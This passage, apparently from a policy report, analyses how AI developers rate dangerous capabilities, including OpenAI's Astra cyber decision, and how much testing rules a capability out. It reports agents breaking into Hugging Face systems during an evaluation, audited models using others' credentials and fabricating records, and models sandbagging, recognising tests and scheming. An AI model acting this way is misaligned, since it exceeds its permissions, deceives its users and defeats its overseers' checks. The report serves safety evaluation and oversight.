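Developers can also define a buffer by scale, which is roughly the amount of computing power used in training. Anthropic had a sixfold scaling buffer, meaning that a model should count as safely below a threshold only if a model trained at six times the scale would be below it too. To check this, testers need to know the score at which danger begins and how quickly scores rise with scale. If a sixfold increase adds 20 points in the example above, the model must score below 50%, but if it adds 40 points, the model must score below 30%. Anthropic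 admitted that its evaluations were not designed to establish this buffer. The sixfold figure therefore reflected how much caution the company wanted, and its tests could not show whether a model met it.

Even a well-measured buffer can run out quickly. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose by 49 points in three months, so a 40-point buffer that seemed large in August would have run out by November.

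Wide buffers also impose safeguards on more models that don't need them, and they can duplicate caution already built into the scores. For example, when OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals to answer biology questions as successes. This prevents refusals from hiding an ability, but it may make a model look more capable than it is.

### What the provisional safeguards cost

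For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the model's replies. At first they blocked only a narrow range of content about biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get around a model's protections. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, giving staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need moderate extra computing power and sometimes to block legitimate questions, and it offered exemptions to vetted users.

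OpenAI's published figures give some idea of how stronger safeguards affect legitimate users. Its monitor for ChatGPT agent first picks out conversations about biology, then judges whether each one is dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different. OpenAI says it chose to catch as much dangerous content as possible, knowing that this would sometimes block safe uses.

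The restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex were lighter. Logged-in users kept monitored access to its advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

In all three cases, the company could release the model without first settling whether it was dangerous, because most of the safeguards were ready or nearly ready. Applying an existing safeguard to another model is a fairly small burden, so it becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of danger. The burden is much greater if the company has to stop work while it builds the safeguards, as OpenAI had to do in part with Astra.

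### Astra

The question for Astra was whether it had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

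OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

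OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how stronger safeguards delayed training and increased computing needs. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other tasks involving Astra. The company estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

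OpenAI was tightening its security partly because of the decision about Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. The rating itself added some requirements. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, whereas it required this for its other advanced models only during training and evaluations.

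When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This strict default has a clear trigger, a clear standard of evidence for overriding it and a deadline, all of which the 7 August announcement lacked. In that announcement, OpenAI said it would keep testing Astra but did not say what result would lift the precaution.

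Tests eventually confirmed that Astra had dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also found and exploited two flaws that were not publicly known.

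Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it used several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results are much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score is. Deciding whether Astra met the definition still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI did not explain how it generalised from the ones it tested.

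OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. By 1 September it considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

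The precaution therefore delayed OpenAI's development by some weeks and limited other people's use of the model. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. However, the precaution also meant that OpenAI had stronger controls in place for 25 days before it confirmed that Astra needed them. If it had waited for proof, people inside the company would have been using a Critical model under weaker controls during that time.

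### Returning to weaker safeguards

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's ASL-3 protections and return to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. This condition is looser than the rule for adopting the protections, which requires them unless a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. A model just below the threshold would meet the condition for removal, but Anthropic's policy would still require the protections. The company would have done better to use the same wording for both decisions.

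OpenAI explained its High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without naming a result that would reverse them. In biology, it extended the precaution to later models, starting with gpt-5-thinking, which it treated as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology seven months after first giving ChatGPT agent that rating.

In the company documents discussed here, no company withdraws a precautionary rating, and only Astra's rating led to a final determination. The lack of withdrawals doesn't show that the other ratings were right, because by the time a company finished a slow study, such as a laboratory trial with novices, it would probably have released a more capable model. It would also have little to gain from clearing the older model if the new one needed the same safeguards.

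### Whether the wording lets a company avoid a finding

A company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability can present itself as cautious without saying that its product could help someone build a weapon. It may also have little reason to run further tests, since a bad result would be embarrassing and a good one might save it little. The phrase doesn't distinguish a 10% chance of danger from a 90% chance, and summaries can easily omit it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) quoted both the company's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence" and chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the model "hits" High.

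Defenders of this approach reply that people need safeguards more than they need a definite finding about what a model can do. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said of ChatGPT agent that he couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to apply safeguards as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. Adopting safeguards without proof also avoids a problem with the lenient default, under which developers can avoid safeguards by testing less.

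The reply is persuasive when the safeguards would be the same either way. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the protections of a High model, so a formal finding would have changed little about its launch. But outsiders have to trust that the protections are real. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, by a writer who tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued that OpenAI's standard for High security was so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

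The objection is stronger when a finding would bring heavier duties. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards the model needed. It was unclear whether this applied to a model that only might have reached Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. That may have been a sensible response to uncertain evidence, but a company could use the same ambiguity to delay a burdensome obligation.

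A company could answer most of the objection by announcing, when it adopts the precaution, which tests would show whether the model has the capability and when it will report the results. Anthropic did not do this for Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did not do it for Astra on 7 August 2026, although it reported a final determination less than four weeks later.

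## How much testing it takes to rule a capability out

Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions with these models because tests had not ruled out a dangerous capability. To rule one out, a developer needs enough failed attempts to show that success is rare, and a reason to think that a dangerous model would have succeeded under the same conditions.

### Counting clean attempts

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate were *p*₀ and the attempts were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. Testers can reject a success rate of *p*₀ or more at significance level *a* when

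(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ *a*

Here *a* is the greatest risk evaluators will accept of clearing a model that succeeds at rate *p*₀. If *p*₀ is 1% and *a* is 5%, they need 299 attempts with no successes.

This is a one-sided test, because testers only want to know whether the model's success rate is below the limit. They try to reject the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least 1% of the time, which works like a strict default. Thirty attempts without a success reject only rates of about 10% or more, so the model still counts as dangerous under that default.

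If a capability never appears in *n* attempts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 300 attempts the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. (For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.) The true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, notes that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that reviewers also ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

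*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies one-sided tests to AI capabilities. It derives exact tests that allow for some successes and calculates each test's power, the chance that a safe model passes. A strict test can fail a model that is well within the limit. For example, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 26% chance of failing a test that allows no successes in 299 attempts. If testers allow one success, they need 473 attempts to rule out a success rate of 1% or more, but this model's chance of failing drops to 8%.

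The paper also offers a sequential test, in which testers check the evidence after each attempt and stop once it is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. The saving must be relative to tests that allow some successes, because a rule that cleared models after fewer than 299 straight failures would clear a model with a 1% success rate more than 5% of the time. Testers also have to fix the stopping rule in advance, since repeating the test until the model is cleared removes the guarantee.

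Testing for several dangers raises the required number of attempts again. If a model is exactly at the limit for ten capabilities, and testers accept a 5% risk of error on each, they have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, which requires 528 clean attempts per capability. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims.

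In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reached a mixed verdict on eight public test suites. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of answering them all harmlessly, but a model that does so for 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance. Suites of this size can therefore support claims about common failures, but not about rare ones.

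How low *p*₀ should be depends on how often an attacker can try. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a success rate of about 0.01%, and showing this takes 29,956 test attempts with no successes. Such a low limit makes most sense for cyberattacks, where an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again. A higher limit may be reasonable for laboratory work if each failed attempt takes weeks.

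### When attempts are related

These counts assume that each attempt is independent, but testers often give a model the same task several times. If it lacks a skill that the task needs, its second failure is little more informative than its first. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ten attempts at each of 30 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 attempts are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from about 1% to about 5%.

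More attempts at the same tasks barely help. If the testers tried each of the 30 tasks 100 times, the 3,000 attempts would provide only as much evidence as 59 independent ones. Writing new tasks would help more, because 299 unrelated tasks tried once each would meet the 1% standard.

A correlation of 0.5 isn't extreme. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates many questions from each underlying rule. Questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times, and the ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither study measured attempts at dangerous tasks, where the correlation could be different.

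Testers cannot estimate the correlation when every score is zero, so they need a figure from easier tasks or from a model that sometimes succeeds. The correction is also approximate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. For the 30 tasks above, this gives a limit of about 3.4%. Reporting the number of tasks as well as attempts matters more than the choice of method.

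### What the developer believed beforehand

Calculating the chance that a model is dangerous requires a prior as well as test results, so a 95% confidence limit doesn't imply a 5% chance of danger. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of attempts and an acceptable one never does. Each failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.99. If acceptable models sometimes succeed too, a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

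The table gives the number of independent clean attempts needed to lower the probability that the model is dangerous to 4.8%. This is the cut-off if leaving safeguards off a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as putting them on a safe one.

| Probability of danger before testing | Attempts needed if acceptable models never succeed | Attempts needed if acceptable models succeed 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
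| 8% | 56 | 110 |
| 20% | 161 | 320 |
| 50% | 299 | 595 |
| 80% | 437 | 870 |
| 95% | 592 | 1,180 |

A reviewer who began 95% sure of danger would still put the probability of danger at about 48% after 299 clean attempts, even on the more favourable assumption. When reviewers start from different priors, the outcome depends on the default. If their priors for danger range from 20% to 80%, a developer under a strict default needs 437 clean attempts to satisfy them all. Under a lenient default that requires 95% confidence in danger to block release, none of them could block it, even with no testing.

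The upper limit depends on the prior, even when the prior is meant to be neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that after ten trials with no events, priors meant to express ignorance can put the 95% upper limit anywhere from almost zero to 24%. They prefer priors based on existing knowledge. In their example, none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new dye for medical scans, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. A prior based on the old dye, which harmed 1.5 patients per 1,000, lowers the limit to 0.11%. An AI developer could use the previous model's record in the same way, but it is a weaker guide because the new model is usually more capable.

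Winkler and colleagues also explain why the upper limit should not be used in further calculations. A screening test for a rare disorder had produced no false positives in about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter tested positive. Using the upper limit for the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their average estimate gave 5.3%. The cautious false-positive rate made the disorder seem less likely, which is another reason to add any margin for caution at the end of the calculation.

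### From a clean result to a claim of inability

Even a very large number of clean attempts only shows how the model did in one test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps from that result to a claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They wrote it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The steps are building a risk model, choosing proxy tasks to represent it, setting up a test, and interpreting the result. A clean result can mislead at any of these steps, and the template lists many of the possible defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail.

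A risk model specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest harmful uses, assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is less certain for AI than for people, because a model's abilities do not always improve together. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, despite doing better on average.

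A developer may also miss methods that governments keep secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies. For entirely new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline, but that plan fails if the developer has published the weights.

The template uses capture-the-flag exercises as a proxy for finding and exploiting flaws. To set a passing score, testers need to know how well people at different skill levels do without the AI. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

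As with OpenAI's three tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, it helps if the proxy is easier than the real task. AISI's simulated networks, for example, are easier targets than real ones because they lack some security features. But easy tests stop being useful as models improve. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber exercises, which would take a person up to 12 hours. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, similarly found that companies could no longer use below-expert scores on biology benchmarks to help rule out risks.

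Once models pass the easy tests, developers have to write harder ones. Failing a harder test is less convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model may have failed at something a real attacker wouldn't need.

Testers can let the model work alone, give it some human oversight, or measure how much it helps people. Any of these tests can understate the danger if testers don't draw out the model's full abilities. For example, testers often cap the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, for each attempt.

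*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how token limits affect performance in up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, the researchers allowed 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as usual, condensed earlier work when it grew too long, and let models submit answers more than once. Performance kept rising past the usual limits on several benchmarks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. The researchers used only simple methods, so a determined attacker might get better performance from the same models.

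AISI's figures show that tests with a small token budget can miss much of what a model can do. The most capable models succeeded 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a particular simulated attack, estimated to take an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. On a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A plateau like that is some evidence that the testers have used enough tokens.

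On a fixed budget, longer attempts mean fewer of them. A team with 750 million tokens could make 300 attempts of 2.5 million each, or 15 of 50 million. If all 300 short attempts failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be 1%, but that would be little evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do. If all 15 long attempts failed, the limit would be 18%, but it would apply to a more realistic attack. The team should first use a few tasks to find the attempt length at which performance levels off, then spend the rest of its budget on attempts of that length.

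Attackers may also have better tools or training data than the testers. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says testers should match the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples) if the company plans to publish its weights. Goemans and colleagues note that a state might have a private collection of security flaws to train on, and recommend conservative thresholds to allow for this.

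Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose an expert team's full testing campaign detects the ability in 90% of capable models and raises a false alarm for 10% of incapable ones. One clean campaign then cuts the odds that a model has the ability ninefold, and two independent ones lower a 50% probability to about 1.2%. It might take thousands of fixed prompts to match a single campaign. A hundred prompts that each build on the last answer count as only one trial. Kaur also finds that laboratories often have suitable control models but almost never report how well their procedures detect the ability in them.

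A test result may be wrong because the testers made mistakes in running or scoring the test, so the template calls for evidence such as an independent review. The model might also have recognised the test or underperformed on purpose. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but a developer should not apply that judgement to later models without new evidence.

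Extra attempts do little to solve this problem. If a capable model would hold back throughout a test, 3,000 clean attempts are no more reassuring than 300, because the model would produce a clean result every time. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 50%, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of holding back in this way. Then no number of clean attempts can bring the probability of danger below about 9%, which is above the 4.8% cut-off. To get under the cut-off, the developer needs separate evidence that the chance of holding back is below 5%.

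Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on examples of the task done well, but this can fail if the examples are a poor fit for the model. Test awareness also weakens a positive control, because if the control model performs as well as it can and the new one does not, the control will make the procedure look more reliable than it is.

Researchers have begun to measure how well outsiders can detect deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trains models to underperform unless a prompt contains a password, and another team tries to identify them among ordinary models. Each underperforming model must improve by at least ten percentage points on at least one task when it receives the password. This requirement makes the contest fair, but a rule-out test may need to detect a much smaller gap. For example, a model that hid a 2% success rate would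 exceed a 1% limit, but its gap would be too small to qualify for the study.

Doubts about these steps matter more for models close to a threshold. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, AISI accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test scores approach the danger level, and that more capable models will need further arguments, such as evidence that safeguards work. Small doubts also add up. If each of the four steps has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument has only an 81% chance, so a developer that reports "95% confidence" based only on the number of attempts is overstating its case.

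### What a rule-out claim must state

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities at all. This is right if the bound has to hold for every future tool and every possible user. A developer can still establish a limited bound, provided that it says what the limits are. For an invented cyber model, the claim might look like this:

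| The claim must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate | The model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at tasks like those tested |
| Confidence | 95%, from 299 unrelated tasks tried once each without a success |
| Elicitation effort | 50 million tokens per attempt, after fine-tuning on expert examples; the same procedure detected the ability in 9 of 10 runs on a control model |
| Conditions | Users reach the model through the company's own service and cannot fine-tune it |
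| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if new tools clearly improve its scores or the company plans to publish the weights |

The confidence figure in this example covers only chance variation between tasks. The developer should argue separately that the tasks are relevant and that the model was trying, and give a probability for each claim if possible.

Developers most easily forget a claim's expiry date, because the claim can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose testers allowed 50 million tokens per attempt when attackers could afford only 10 million. If the price of tokens halved every six months, attackers could afford more than 50 million after about 14 months. Slow studies have a similar problem. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during a single trial of how much AI helps people with biology. The trial's result would not automatically apply to any of them,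 so each developer would have to show that the old evidence covered its model or test again.

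## Which assumptions a safety case may take as given

Ruling out one dangerous ability rarely shows that a model is safe enough. The developer must combine that result with claims about safeguards, users and the model's behaviour, and some of those claims depend on untested assumptions. A reviewer who rejected every such assumption could never approve a safety case, so reviewers need a way to decide which ones to accept.

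### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers usually build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the model does not secretly work against its developer". Evidence includes test results, logs and records of how the developer built the system. An argument is the reasoning from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one.

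In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards, as a complement to its own safety cases. One of them is Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that Apollo will examine:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
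2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about detectable reasoning supports the claims about tests and internal use. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any sign, clean tests and clean logs would be weak evidence. The claim about training depends less on detection, because a lack of incentive would make subversion less likely even if nobody could detect it.

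Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, OpenAI would still have to assume that the models had real opportunities for subversion in the past, and that staff will keep using the versions Apollo assessed, to conclude that next month's internal use will be safe. A reviewer who checks only the evidence can miss assumptions like these, because they connect the evidence to the claim and are not part of the evidence itself.

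### Testing an assumption

A reviewer can ask four questions about any assumption:

- Has the developer stated it?
- Does the conclusion depend on it?
- Would anyone notice if it failed?
- Who must act then, and what must they do?

A reviewer can test whether the conclusion depends on an assumption by supposing that the assumption is false and checking whether the rest of the case still supports the conclusion. If it does, the assumption needs little attention. Otherwise, somebody has to be able to detect in time that the assumption has failed and have the authority to respond.

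Here is how three assumptions might fare in an invented case for using a model inside a company:

| Stated assumption | If it is false | Would anyone notice? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the version that assessors tested | The test results may not apply | Yes, an automatic version check would show it | The engineer in charge withdraws the untested version |
| The model's written reasoning reveals its plans | Clean logs lose most of their value | Sometimes, through regular tests with known answers | The head of safety suspends any use that relies on the logs |
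| The tests covered every situation that might lead to subversion | The model may behave well until a new situation arises | Perhaps only after the harm | Nobody could act in time |

The safety case may assume that the versions match. It may rely on the written reasoning only as long as the regular tests support it. It should not assume that the tests cover everything, so it needs protections that would work even if the tests missed something.

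### Two ways to defeat a claim

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that contradict a conclusion from those that undermine the evidence for it. Suppose a wall looks red. If a reliable witness says the wall is white, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the wall isn't red. If a red lamp is shining on the wall, that is an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

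A log of a model disabling a safeguard would rebut the claim that it never attempts subversion, whereas evidence that the model recognised its tests would undercut the claim by making the test results weaker support for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises an undercutting doubt about the alignment benchmarks on which companies report scores. These benchmarks measure whether models behave as their developers intend, but she writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She can raise this doubt without showing that any model is misaligned.

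When an undercutting defeater removes the developer's evidence of safety without providing evidence of danger, as when sandbagging invalidates a test, what the developer does next depends on the default assumption. A rebutting defeater is evidence of danger, so the developer must respond to it whatever the default is.

A model that recognises a test may still behave better in real use than its score suggests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real uses of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

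In 57% to 84% of test attempts and 5% to 24% of real uses, the models wrote that someone was testing them. Their success seems to have depended most on what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 23% when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and real cases match only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

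A developer therefore can't repair an undercut result by subtracting a few points for caution, because the error could be in either direction. It needs evidence that doesn't share the flaw. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of real behaviour and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish tasks and models that fabricated records without telling the user. These findings rebut any claim that the models never do such things, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use, because the auditors were looking for the worst cases.

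### Building confidence by removing doubts

Reviewers tend to look for evidence that supports a claim, and they can find a lot of it without examining a serious doubt. Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, starts from the doubts. Developers of a safety case list every reason they can think of to doubt it, called a defeater, including reasons to distrust the evidence. They try to eliminate each defeater, then report how many they eliminated out of how many they identified.

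Take the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A team might list four doubts:

- the logs are incomplete;
- reviewers overlooked an attempt;
- a model hid its reasoning;
- no model had a good opportunity.

Suppose the team checks the logs against billing records, confirms that reviewers catch fake subversion attempts it plants, and finds many occasions when subversion would have been easy. That removes three of the four doubts, but the fourth, hidden reasoning, could be more serious than the other three combined. A team can also improve its count by listing doubts that are easy to remove, and the count omits any that nobody thought of.

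Under Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, reviewers should accept a case only if no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. As far as possible, the smaller claims should together guarantee the larger claim they support, so that any gap in the reasoning is visible. Because this standard doesn't depend on counting, the doubt about hidden reasoning would be enough to block the case by itself. The standard is stricter about known doubts, but it still relies on reviewers to think of any that haven't been raised.

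Some doubts will remain after any review. A developer can narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, for example by approving the model only for tasks where hidden reasoning could do little damage. It can add a safeguard that works even if the doubt is justified. Or it can accept the doubt as a stated risk, with an estimated probability and the name of the person who accepted it. A developer that accepts risks this way also needs a limit on their total, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

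### Whether to presume misalignment

The hardest default to choose is whether to assume that a model is aligned. Under a strict default, a developer treats each new model as misaligned until evidence shows otherwise. The most worrying form of misalignment is scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) defines as AI systems hiding their true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever someone might be watching, so good behaviour is weaker evidence against scheming than against an ordinary fault.

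Suppose a developer's evidence is already favourable and puts the probability of scheming at 3%. The developer wants the probability of a catastrophe to be no higher than 0.25% and assumes, for simplicity, that a scheming model would cause one. It can work out how much more evidence it needs by converting both figures to odds:

- 3% is 0.03/0.97, or odds of 0.0309.
- 0.25% is 0.0025/0.9975, or odds of 0.00251.
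- 0.0309/0.00251 is about 12.3.

The new evidence must be at least 12.3 times as likely if the model is safe as it is if the model is scheming. Evidence that is 13 times as likely would be just enough. The requirement depends heavily on the starting point and the target:

| Probability of scheming so far | Evidence needed to reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 times likelier if safe | 99 times | 399 times |
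| 20% | 4.8 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 2.1 times | 11 times | 44 times |
| 3% | None | 3.1 times | 12.3 times |

A clean test result can be 12.3 times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one only if the scheming model would nearly always fail the test. If safe models always pass, a scheming one can have at most about an 8% chance of passing. Extra tests add little if a scheming model would recognise them all as tests, and the same is true for a model that holds back its abilities.

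A safety case can meet the target by relying on protections that would hold against a scheming model. If the probability of scheming stays at 3%, those protections can fail no more than one time in twelve. The safety case can also combine protections with evidence of alignment. If that evidence is four times as likely to be seen with a safe model as with a scheming one, the protections can fail about one time in three.

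The argument for presuming misalignment is that trusting a scheming model is much worse than distrusting a safe one. If it is about 400 times as bad, which is plausible for a model that could cause a catastrophe, the error-cost formula supports a limit of 0.25%. The best argument against the presumption is that a developer may never be able to displace it. If no achievable test would bring the probability of misalignment below 0.25%, "misaligned until shown otherwise" is a permanent worst-case assumption, and a developer that promises to lift it after testing is misleading people.

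For highly capable models, a developer should design its protections as if the model might be scheming. Evidence of alignment can lower the estimate of the remaining risk, but the safety case should not depend on that evidence alone. This assumption is unnecessary for a model too weak to do much harm if wrongly trusted.

### When a good record carries over

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers misalignment among other risks, argues partly from experience with earlier models. This evidence has an advantage over tests, because the models in OpenAI's study were much less likely to think they were being tested during real use. But a clean record may lower the probability of scheming very little. If a scheming model had an 80% chance of behaving well throughout its months of use, a safe model would be only 1.25 times as likely as a scheming one to have a clean record. That record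 would lower a 3% probability of scheming to 2.4%. If the earlier models weren't capable of scheming, their good behaviour isn't evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

The developer also has to argue that the successor resembles the old model in the ways that matter. Suppose that the old model's record and other evidence have brought its probability of scheming down to 0.25%. There is a 10% chance that something about the successor makes this evidence irrelevant, in which case the developer would return to its original estimate of 20%. The probability for the successor is then

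(0.9 × 0.25%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.2%

Almost all of this comes from the chance of a relevant change, so a longer record for the old model would barely help. To get the successor's figure below 0.5%, the developer would need to show that the chance of a relevant change is below about 1.3%.

A track record can quickly lose its value. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and improved the model's alignment. OpenAI explains that such models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Even an accurate record on short tasks would have been a poor guide to how this model behaved.

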